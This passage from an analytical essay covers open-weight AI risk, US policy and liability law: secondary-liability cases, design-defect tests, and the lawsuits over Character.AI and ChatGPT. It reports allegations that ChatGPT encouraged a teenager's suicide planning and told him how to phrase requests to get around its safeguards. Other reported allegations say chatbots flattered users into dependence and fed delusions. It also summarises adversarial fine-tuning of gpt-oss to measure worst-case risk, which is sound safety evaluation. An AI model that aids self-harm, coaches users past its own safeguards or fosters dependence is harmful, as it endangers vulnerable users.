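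OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, its own closed model, and with three open Chinese models. It had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On four internal biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, one of the Chinese models. On most biology tests, at least one existing open model matched or nearly matched the unaltered gpt-oss. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that even the altered model did not reach "High". These findings contributed to the decision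 to publish the weights.

Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same hostile training, so their study overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to those models. But a real attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than they did, because their training sets were small and they did not try training the model on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI also had a conflict of interest, since it was assessing a model it wanted to release.

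OpenAI halved several sets of biology data before training gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology as a similar OpenAI model trained on all of it. This does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*. A model can still learn a great deal from half of a large collection, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter removed every document it flagged.

Wallace and colleagues called the marginal risk small, but warned that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any single release making a clear jump. They expected that even small open models might one day rate as "High". Their reassuring results describe gpt-oss in 2025. A year later, the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third among all models, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Xinhua. Anyone assessing a model like that cannot point to a stronger open model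 as proof that the danger already exists.

### American policy from 2024 to late 2026

The US government first studied the question at length under President Biden. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised against restricting the open models then available (NTIA, 2024). It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, NTIA advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence, be ready to act, and keep the option of restricting certain classes of weights later.

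Monitoring open models for evidence of harm before restricting them was reasonable when the evidence was thin and the models were weak. But evidence of harm from a published model can justify restricting only the next one, so monitoring needs to include tests before release to prevent the first serious case.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration moved from tolerating open models to encouraging them. It let developers decide whether to publish their models, and hoped that American open models would become standards around the world. But a year later the strongest open models were Chinese. Xinhua reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and that Alibaba planned to publish another model almost as large as K3. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the administration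 considered acting against open models. Its options included sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of stealing American research through distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers.

Amodei argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would not stop attacks, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. (California's vetoed bill SB 1047 and the EU's AI Act, which partly exempts open-source models, had already raised the question of whether open models should follow the same rules.)

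The White House chose a much weaker approach. On 4 August 2026 it showed AI companies a plan for testing advanced models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that open models would be exempt. The plan is voluntary, and the White House did not intend to publish it, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) cited sources who told American media that the plan asks for tests only of closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, though officials might review open models later if their abilities jump.

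The exemption makes sense if American open models are too weak to need testing. As a general rule it is backwards, because a company can repair or withdraw a closed model after a mistake, while an open model has to be safe enough when it is released. A test of abilities applied to both kinds would exempt weak open models but not strong ones.

The administration has not made open models a priority either. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that they were missing from the White House's August list of 15 technologies critical to national security. By mid-October, the administration had neither banned Chinese open models nor put their makers on the Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organisations. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes narrower measures, including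 bans on government purchases.

In November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls it the largest open model in the world. The American testing plan would not have applied to this model even without the exemption for open models, because the plan covers only American companies. Amodei accepts that effective testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible, because they would endanger China too.

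## When a supplier answers for a customer's wrong

Testing a model before release can prevent harm. Once a customer has used a product to hurt somebody, the victim may want to sue the supplier too, often because the customer is hard to find or has no money. Such cases have made American judges decide how much of the responsibility claim, that users alone answer for the harm they do with a tool, is law. Lawyers call the subject secondary liability, meaning legal responsibility for helping or encouraging a wrong that someone else commits. (Liability for a product's own bad design is a separate matter.)

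### A machine for copying television

In 1976, Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, a machine that recorded television programmes at home. They sought damages from Sony, rather than from the viewers who had recorded their films, and an order to stop it making and selling the machine. Sony won by five votes to four in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984).

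The Copyright Act does not specify when a company is liable for its customers' copying, so Justice John Paul Stevens borrowed a rule from patent law. Under that rule, a seller is not liable for contributory infringement, which means helping another person infringe, merely because it sells an ordinary product that also has lawful uses. This holds even if most of the actual use is unlawful, because the product "need merely be capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

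Both sides had found in surveys that most owners used the Betamax mainly to watch a programme once, at a more convenient time. Stevens held that this was lawful for two reasons. Many broadcasters and rights holders, including the big professional sports leagues, did not mind. Even recording the studios' own programmes to watch at home was fair use, an exception to copyright, because the studios had not shown that it was likely to harm them.

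Stevens worried about who would control the machine. Universal and Disney together owned well under 10% of what was on television. If they had won, they could in effect have decided whether anyone could buy a video recorder, including people who only wanted to record hockey.

Stevens did not say how much lawful use is enough, because watching programmes later at home was plainly enough. He also did not have to decide what happens when a seller wants its customers to break the law, because there was no evidence that Sony wanted this. Sony's only contact with its customers was at the moment of sale, whereas a company that runs an online service deals with its customers every day.

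### Advertising to Napster's users

Grokster and StreamCast gave away programs that let people copy files directly from one another's computers. A statistician hired by film and music companies found that nearly 90% of the files available on one network were copyrighted. The lower courts excused Grokster and StreamCast, partly because their software used no central server, so the two companies did not know about particular acts of copying as they happened.

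In *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously overturned that decision. It held that a company that distributes a product in order to promote infringement, and shows this by its words or actions, is liable for the infringement that results, even if the product has lawful uses. The opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, describes how Grokster and StreamCast tried to attract former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that copyright holders had sued. StreamCast's chief technology officer wrote, "The goal is to get in trouble with the law and get sued." Neither company tried to filter out copyrighted files, and both earned more from advertising as people copied more. The justices sent the case back to the lower courts. Grokster closed that year, and a trial judge found StreamCast liable in 2006.

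The Court added that knowing about infringement, or providing ordinary technical support or product updates, would not have been enough for liability. NSO's engineers did far more than that for their customers. The Court again declined to say how much lawful use is substantial, and six justices split evenly in separate opinions. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and two others thought the evidence of lawful file sharing was mostly anecdotal and too weak to end the case in the companies' favour. Justice Stephen Breyer and two others thought about 10% lawful use was enough, since the comparable figure for the Betamax had been about 9%.

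### Social networks and a terrorist attack

In 2017, a gunman acting for the Islamic State (ISIS) killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a law against aiding and abetting international terrorism. They alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their services, and that their recommendation algorithms had shown its videos to people likely to be interested. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a company aids and abets a wrong only if it consciously and culpably takes part in it to help it succeed. The less a company helped, the stronger the evidence of its guilty state of mind must be, and vice versa. The Court ruled unanimously against the family, who had not alleged that the companies gave ISIS special treatment or that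 the gunman had used their services to plan the attack.

### A statute for gun makers

Congress wrote much of the responsibility claim into law for one industry. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 followed a series of lawsuits against gun companies over shootings by other people. It bars most such suits against makers and sellers of guns and ammunition. The Act's stated purpose is to prevent suits over harm "solely caused" by the criminal or unlawful misuse of guns. Congress thus assumed that misuse can be the sole cause of the harm, which is disputed, because in Boston the calibre of the gun seems to have affected whether the victim died.

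The Act has several exceptions. A victim can sue a dealer who supplied a gun to someone the dealer knew, or should have known, was likely to use it dangerously. That dealer resembles the shopkeeper who sells a knife to a man planning to stab his brother. Another exception, quoted in Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), covers a company that "knowingly violated" a law on selling or marketing guns, if the violation led to the harm. Families of nine people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used this exception to sue the rifle maker Remington over its advertising, and Remington's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. The Act also allows suits against people convicted of supplying guns for crimes, suits over broken contracts and warranties, and some suits over defective guns. But if someone fired a defective gun while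 deliberately committing a crime, the Act treats that person's act as the sole legal cause of the injuries.

The gun industry would have had less need for a special statute if ordinary law already held only users liable. Makers of knives and hammers have no such statute. Supporters of the Act can reply that gun makers were winning many of the cases but needed relief from the legal costs. Congress did not accept the whole neutrality argument, however. Federal law still regulates the sale of guns as well as their use, by requiring dealers to have licences.

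Mexico tried to use the exception for knowing violations when it sued seven American gun manufacturers and a distributor over guns that had reached drug cartels. It argued that the manufacturers had aided and abetted illegal sales by American dealers. The manufacturers sold to distributors, who sold to dealers, and some dealers supplied the cartels' buyers. On 5 June 2025, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Mexico, according to SCOTUSblog's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*.

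Justice Elena Kagan's opinion applied the test from the nightclub case. She had "little doubt" that some illegal sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales, so it needed to allege help that was "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers knew which dealers were supplying the cartels, or that they treated those dealers differently from honest ones. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) quotes Kagan's conclusion that a manufacturer does not become an accomplice to "every unaffiliated retailer" by failing to make it obey the law.

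Smith & Wesson's lawyer, Noel Francisco, told the ABA Journal that the Court had agreed "we are not legally responsible for criminals misusing that product". The ruling was narrower than that. As the headline of Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* indicates, a manufacturer could still lose if it knowingly helped a particular dealer arm a cartel. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson rejected the suit for a different reason. In a separate opinion that SCOTUSblog's Amy Howe quotes, she wrote that Mexico was attacking practices that "legislatures and voters have declined to prohibit". In her view, people who think the industry's lawful practices are dangerous should take their complaint to a legislature.

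### A billion-dollar verdict against Cox

Cox Communications provides internet connections to about six million subscribers. Over about two years, a firm working for Sony Music and other music companies sent Cox 163,148 notices that people were using particular connections to copy music illegally. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts, which it said ended 98% of the identified infringement. But it permanently cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, while disconnecting hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion for 10,017 works. An appeals court threw out that sum but still held Cox liable for contributory infringement, because it had kept serving people it knew would infringe.

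The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision on 25 March 2026 in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, said that a provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or that the service was tailored to it. Cox had done neither, and knowing about the infringement was not enough. The law professor Tyler Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, notes that the majority seems to have rejected a test that appeals courts had used for more than 50 years, which made a company liable if it knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it.

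Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have kept other grounds for liability, such as aiding and abetting. She thought the music companies had failed to prove intent because their notices identified an internet connection but not the person using it. The person copying the music might be anyone in the house, or a neighbour who knew the Wi-Fi password. Cox also served hospitals, military bases and smaller internet companies with thousands of customers.

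The decision extends the protection Sony won in the 1984 Betamax case from a single sale to a continuing service. Sony had no contact with its buyers after the sale, but Cox could have disconnected any subscriber at any time.

### One image generator in three versions

Suppose a company runs an AI image generator on its own computers and charges $10 a month. Most customers make logos and birthday cards, but some copy a fox from a popular comic and sell it on T-shirts without the artist's permission.

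The company is probably not liable for contributory infringement. Its generator has many lawful uses, and it has not encouraged anyone to copy the fox. *Cox* suggests that the company will not become liable just by knowing about the infringement, even if the artist sends it a list of 40 accounts selling the shirts. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) says the decision makes it harder to win suits against companies whose tools some people use to infringe, and mentions generative AI as an example. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) expects "profound implications" for AI companies.

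The artist could also argue that the company is vicariously liable. Vicarious liability applies to a company that profits directly from an infringement and has the right and ability to stop it, even if the company doesn't know about the infringement. The appeals court cleared Cox of this because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. The generator's flat fee should help the company in the same way, but it would be in a weaker position if it also took a dollar for every shirt. Finally, the artist could argue that the company itself is the copier, because its computers drew the fox. If a court agreed, the tests for secondary liability would not matter, since they apply only when someone else commits the infringement.

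In the second version, the company does not change the program but advertises it to shirt sellers as a way to get the fox tonight without paying for a licence. Liability for contributory infringement would probably begin here. As in *Grokster*, the company's words would show that it wanted people to infringe, and the program's use for birthday cards would not excuse it. The artist would still have to prove that somebody had copied the fox. The company's failure to block such requests would not be enough to make it liable, but it would now be further evidence of its intent.

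In the third version, the company stops advertising the fox but rebuilds the generator so that it draws only characters from this comic, sized for T-shirts and without the artist's signature. A court could infer an unlawful purpose from a product that is "good for nothing else". The company would reply that people could use the generator for parodies, or that the artist's own licensees could use it to make authorised shirts. These uses might be rare, but the Supreme Court has never said how much lawful use is enough. The artist might therefore find it easier to sue over a general generator advertised for copying the fox than over a specialised one with no such advertisement. The artist's case would be strongest if the company had both built the generator to copy the fox and advertised it for that purpose.

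*Cox* interprets copyright law, so the result could differ for another kind of wrong, such as the sexual images people made with Grok. A court applying the general law of aiding and abetting would pay more attention to what the company knew about a particular victim and customer. Sotomayor gives the example of someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody. The law can treat the person who supplied the gun as having intended the shooting, even if they did not want it. If a woman tells an AI company which customer is making sexual images of her, and the company keeps making them for him, it is much more involved than Twitter was in the nightclub attack. Mann (2026), in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, nonetheless expects *Cox* to come up in disputes about AI systems that go wrong without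 anyone intending it.

### Protected suppliers are not neutral tools

These decisions protect companies that supply a product without culpable intent or culpable help. They do not establish that a tool has no moral character, and some of their reasoning counts against that claim. When a court infers an unlawful purpose from a product with no lawful use, it treats the product's design as evidence, much as Miller does with the death-camp furnaces. Pitt could accept this inference, because the purpose belongs to the seller.

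The decisions give no support to the causal claim, that tools don't change what people do. In *Grokster*, the Court said there were signs that easy copying was "fostering disdain for copyright protection", which would mean the software was changing what people thought was right. In the nightclub case, the justices described the recommendation algorithms as "agnostic as to the nature of the content", but an algorithm can treat all videos alike and still bring a terrorist group many more recruits. The Court did not deny that the services were valuable to ISIS, but criticised the appeals court for focusing on that value when it should have asked whether the companies had culpably taken part.

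A company can also avoid liability and still deserve blame. Sotomayor imagines a man who tells an internet provider that he needs a new connection because a more scrupulous company cut him off after years of piracy. Under the majority's rule, the provider can sell him one without being liable for what he copies. Morally, that provider resembles the shopkeeper who knowingly sold the knife, although a stabbing does far more harm.

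### Keeping products on sale without rewarding ignorance

Courts protect suppliers mainly to keep useful products on sale. In *Grokster*, the Court said that the rule from the Betamax case "leaves breathing room for innovation and a vigorous commerce". The history of the video recorder supports this reasoning. Two studios had tried to stop the machine, but by the end of the 1980s Hollywood was earning more from video cassettes than from cinema tickets in the United States. Strict liability for customers' wrongs can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. If Cox had to disconnect every address that attracted complaints, a hospital could lose its internet connection because of one visitor's downloads.

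How much protection suppliers need depends partly on the size of the damages. Suppose a company earns $5 in profit per customer, and one customer in 1,000 does $2,000 worth of harm. If the company had to pay for all of that harm, it would lose an average of $2 per customer and could keep selling the product. At $100,000 for each wrong, roughly what the jury awarded per work against Cox, the average cost would be $100 per customer, and the company would probably have to raise its price sharply or close. Congress could reduce this danger by limiting damages, without excusing suppliers who knowingly help.

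The main objection to the protection is that it rewards companies for not checking what their customers do. If liability depends on knowledge, a company that checks acquires knowledge that a victim can use against it. In the nightclub case, it helped the companies that they did little or no screening before people posted videos. The family also alleged that Google had reviewed and approved ISIS videos in order to share advertising revenue, but this claim failed because the complaint lacked details such as how much money was involved. The lower courts in *Grokster* had similarly excused companies that could not see what people were copying. One of them, StreamCast, had blocked the internet addresses of organisations it suspected of monitoring its network.

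Courts have a partial remedy for this. In a 2011 patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB*, the Supreme Court held that deliberately avoiding a fact one believes is probably true can count as knowing it. This rule helps only where liability depends on knowledge. Under *Cox*, knowledge alone no longer makes a company liable for contributory copyright infringement, so a provider has less reason to avoid looking for infringement, but also less reason to act on what it finds. Sotomayor warned that internet providers could now serve every infringer "without lifting a finger".

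She also thought the decision undid a compromise Congress made in 1998. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act shields internet providers from some copyright claims if, among other things, they have a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers. Cox's lawyer conceded that this provision would have no effect in future under the rule Cox wanted. Thomas answered that the 1998 law only creates a defence and never made providers liable. His reading of the text is fair, but it leaves providers little reason to keep such policies. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could define what counts as materially contributing to an infringement, or make some of the 1998 law's requirements mandatory.

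A duty to act on specific and credible complaints would address much of the objection. Sony could still have sold the Betamax under such a duty, since it could do nothing about a recorder already in someone's living room. The duty would also have required little more of Cox than its own policy, under which a subscriber could lose service after 13 notices. It would need an exception for connections that many people share, such as a hospital's. An AI company with individual accounts would seldom need that exception, because it can usually tell which account was used to request the fox.

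## Design defects, foreseeable misuse and chatbots

A company that is not liable for its customers' wrongs can still be liable for its own design. If a ladder's rungs are too thin to hold an adult, an injured painter can sue the maker without showing that anyone intended harm or that anything is wrong with ladders in general. The painter has to show a design defect, a fault in the plan of a product and therefore in every unit. Judges ask whether the design was unreasonably dangerous and whether the maker could have chosen a safer one, without having to decide whether an object can be good or bad.

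### Two tests for a dangerous design

American courts use two main tests for design defects. Under the first, the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Ordinary people know without an engineer's help that a car should not catch fire at a traffic light. The test works badly when they have no clear expectation, for example about how a car's frame should bend in a collision at a particular angle.

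The risk-utility test weighs the dangers of a design against its benefits and considers the cost of a safer design. In many states, the victim must propose a reasonable alternative design. In California, once the victim has proved that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

Suppose a company sells 100,000 electric heaters without a switch that cuts the power when something covers the vents. The switch would cost $4 per heater, or $400,000 in all. It would prevent 25 fires that each do $50,000 of damage, or $1.25 million, so the company should have fitted it. Suppose also that 20 of those fires start because people dry clothes on the heater, which the label warns against. If only the other five fires counted, the benefit would be $250,000, which is less than the switches would cost.

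Courts generally count all 25, because anyone who sells heaters can expect people to dry socks on them. This is foreseeable misuse, meaning use against the maker's instructions that the maker could reasonably have expected. Misuse usually defeats a claim only when the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. A maker also cannot rely on the label if a cheap switch would have prevented fires that the label did not. Courts therefore reject the responsibility claim here, since the person who ignored the label and the company that left out the switch can both be at fault.

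Legislators sometimes stop courts from weighing risks in this way. After a gunman killed eight people in a San Francisco office tower in 1993, victims and their families sued Navegar, which made two of his guns. California's highest court ruled for Navegar in 2001 because a state law barred courts from finding a gun defective on the ground that its risks outweighed its benefits. The legislature repealed that law the following year.

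### A filter that recorded speed

In May 2017, three young men died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at about 113 miles per hour and hit a tree. Minutes earlier, one of the passengers had opened Snapchat, an app for sharing pictures, and used its Speed Filter, which printed the user's speed on a photograph. The parents of two of the men sued the app's maker, Snap, for negligent design. They alleged that Snapchat gave out trophies without explaining how to earn them, and that many users thought a picture taken at 100 miles per hour would win one. Snap had warned users not to use the filter while driving, but the parents alleged that it knew or should have known of news articles, a petition, an earlier lawsuit and at least three accidents connected with the filter.

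A trial judge dismissed the suit under Section 230, a 1996 law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post. A federal appeals court reversed that decision in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Judge Kim McLane Wardlaw wrote that a manufacturer has a duty to design a reasonably safe product, and that this duty has nothing to do with publishing. Snap could have met that duty without changing anything its users posted. The parents objected to Snap's filter and reward system, which they said together encouraged people to speed, rather than to the picture the passenger took.

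Snap had argued that its filter was a content-neutral tool, one that works the same way whatever a user posts. Wardlaw answered that companies can face liability even for "neutral tools" if the claim does not blame them for other people's content. A tool can be neutral in this sense and still change behaviour. Snap's filter would have displayed a cyclist's speed just as it displayed a racing driver's, but a cyclist could not have reached 100 miles per hour.

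The court decided only that Section 230 did not protect Snap. It did not decide whether the filter was defective or had caused the crash. In *The Ninth Circuit's Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat's Speed Filter*, Goldman (2021) predicted that the parents would probably lose when the case returned to the trial court. He also thought Section 230 would still apply when an alleged defect causes harm through other users' posts. Snap removed the filter the month after the ruling.

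In a Georgia case, the victim was not using the app. Wentworth Maynard suffered brain damage when a driver who was allegedly using the same filter hit his car. In 2022, the Supreme Court of Georgia held that a manufacturer's duty to reduce foreseeable risks has no blanket exception for misuse by someone else, even when the misuse is intentional.

### Characters that said they were real

Chatbots made it harder to separate a product from the words people read on it. Character.AI is an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using it in April 2023 and became deeply attached to a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

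Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead in 2025. At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so she did not decide whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death.

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, to which strict product liability does not apply. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products, and have dismissed claims that a violent video game was defective because it inspired a killing. Conway applied the same distinction to Garcia's complaint, holding that the app was a product insofar as the claims arose from defects in the app, but not insofar as they arose from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included missing age checks, no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and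 characters that stammered, appeared to type and often insisted they were real people.

Conway allowed Character Technologies to assert its users' free speech right to receive the chatbot's output. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had compared its chatbots to video games and social networks without explaining why "words strung together" by a language model communicate anything.

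Conway found that the company had a duty on the ground that a company must take precautions against a foreseeable risk that it creates and can control. She rejected the narrower argument that the company's control over its app gave it the kind of duty a hospital has towards a patient in its custody. She dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

Conway later refused to let the company appeal immediately, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle on undisclosed terms. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) notes that they did so before any decision on the merits. Other judges may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

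### The Raine family's suit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, first used OpenAI's ChatGPT for help with homework. He killed himself in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, filed *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) that August against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their claims include wrongful death, negligence, and strict liability for a design defect and for failure to warn. They allege that ChatGPT "validated, encouraged and assisted" Adam in planning his death, according to *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a statement by the Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups representing them.

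The Raines blame specific features of GPT-4o, the model Adam was using. They say it remembered personal details he confided, expressed sympathy as a friend would, tended to agree with him, and ended its replies in ways that kept him talking. They also allege that OpenAI cut short its safety testing to release the model ahead of a Google product, and that its monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. One of their claims, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains, uses the consumer-expectation test, and parents presumably do not expect a homework assistant to help their child plan his death.

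To meet the risk-utility test, the Raines had to identify a safer design, and they pointed to one OpenAI already had. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that the company blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm. If that is true, OpenAI can hardly argue that it couldn't build such a safeguard. It can still argue that the two cases differ, because refusing to print song lyrics hurts nobody, while abruptly refusing to answer a suicidal teenager might make things worse.

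In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and attributed the harm, at least partly, to his misuse of ChatGPT. It noted that its terms of use barred anyone under 18 from using the service without a parent's consent, and barred all users from asking for help to harm themselves or bypassing its safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it.

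The terms of use are a weak defence to the design claim. Like the label on the heater, a rule against using the chatbot for self-harm shows that the company expects some people to try. OpenAI also knew that teenagers used ChatGPT, whatever the terms required. The defence would be stronger if Adam had defeated a well-designed safeguard in a way nobody could have predicted, but the Raines allege that ChatGPT itself told him how to phrase a request so that it would answer.

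OpenAI also disputes that product liability law applies. Its filings call ChatGPT a "software based service", according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). That description is accurate, but it is a poor reason to exempt the company from design duties, because OpenAI runs the service and can therefore correct a dangerous design after release.

MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that early in 2026 a California judge granted a request to coordinate Raine's case with 11 others and paused them all until a trial judge was appointed. By July there were about two dozen suits, and the families' lawyers expected at least 50, according to Swift (2026) in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against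 OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 suits on 1 December. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* to a San Francisco courtroom, published the same day, describes families who do not yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible.

### Victims who never opened ChatGPT

Some lawsuits against OpenAI allege that ChatGPT led a user to hurt someone else. A woman has sued the company in a Florida federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 attack in which a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have stopped him.

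Another pair of suits concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, a Connecticut man who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. The two estates allege that ChatGPT was defective and fed his delusion that people were conspiring against him. OpenAI asked a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the suit by Soelberg's estate because a similar one was under way in state court. Seeborg refused and accused the company of repeatedly misstating the law, Courthouse News reports. His ruling was about which court should hear the case and did not address whether ChatGPT was defective.

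States have also sued. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI and then brought what Rinkerman (2026) calls the first suit by a state against the company and Altman. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states share the same lawyers and that long passages of their complaints are identical. Nine state courts may therefore consider much the same claims and could reach different answers.

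The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of saying that its products were safe, especially for children, when they were not. They allege that ChatGPT assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They also say that it flatters users and mimics human emotion to make them dependent, and that the company collected children's data without proper consent. OpenAI replies that it has built strong protections for younger users. No court has made findings on these allegations.

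False advertising is in some ways easier to prove than a design defect. A state does not have to show that ChatGPT caused a particular death if it can show that the company's promises misled the public. Such a claim also avoids much of the dispute about neutrality, because a company can lie about a neutral product. But a state that wins may only get the company to advertise more carefully, without any change to the chatbot.

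### Was it the user's own act?

Courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that relieved other people of liability, with exceptions for hospitals and jailers. The rule makes sense when the defendant could not have expected the death, but much less when the death is the danger that a safer design would have guarded against. Similarly, if a balcony railing gives way, the victim's leaning on it does not relieve the maker of liability.

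The better form of this defence is the factual claim that Adam Raine would have died on the same day without ChatGPT, in which case no design choice caused his death. His parents have to show that ChatGPT made a difference, and his earlier suicidal thoughts bear on that. Braga and Cook could compare hundreds of shootings in Boston to estimate the effect of a gun's calibre, but a jury in a case like this has only one person's history. The record of his conversations may help, since it contains what he asked, what ChatGPT replied and how his plans changed.

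In California, a jury can divide fault between the user and the company, even in a strict liability case. If it valued the harm at $10 million and assigned 30% of the fault to the user, the company would owe at most $7 million. A jury might assign most of the fault to an adult who spent hours defeating careful safeguards, but very little to a teenager in a crisis.

### Foreseeing a stranger's crime

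OpenAI's argument in the Florida State case combines two questions. One is whether the company should have known that this particular man was planning a shooting and warned somebody. The other is whether it should have expected that some of its many users would plan violence, and designed ChatGPT accordingly. OpenAI can be right about the first and still lose on the second. Car makers, for example, fit seat belts in every car because some customers will crash, even though they don't know which ones.

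A duty to warn the police would also have drawbacks that a design duty does not. To find the few dangerous users, OpenAI would have to examine everybody's conversations, and it would sometimes send police to the homes of harmless people, such as someone writing a novel. Since a 1976 ruling, California has required psychotherapists to protect identifiable people whom their patients threaten, but a therapist knows the patient and can judge how serious a threat is. It would be reasonable to limit any similar duty for AI companies to cases where staff have already seen a specific and credible threat.

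The design claim also has a weakness, because it requires a design that would have prevented the harm. If ChatGPT gave the gunman only facts that he could have found in a library, refusing to answer might have changed nothing. But if it encouraged him over many conversations, as the suit alleges, the comparison with a library fails, because a book can't respond to a reader's doubts about whether to go through with a killing.

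AI companies' own warnings have made it harder for them to deny that they foresaw harm. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, write that no industry has documented its own foreseeable risks so publicly, and expect company lawyers to press for less candour. That would be bad for safety, but silence protects a company less in a design case than in one about secondary liability, because a plaintiff can win a design claim by showing that the company *should* have foreseen the danger. Actual knowledge matters more for punitive damages. VandeHei and Allen add that companies can cite their warnings as evidence that they took care.

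### Free speech

The free speech argument would give chatbot companies the broadest protection if it succeeded. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argues that chatbots' output can reflect expressive choices by their creators and users, and that users have a right to receive it. It warns that without this protection, governments could ban chatbots that criticise them. FIRE, another free speech group, says that Conway departed from a long tradition of giving new ways of communicating the same protection as the printing press. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, also criticises her ruling.

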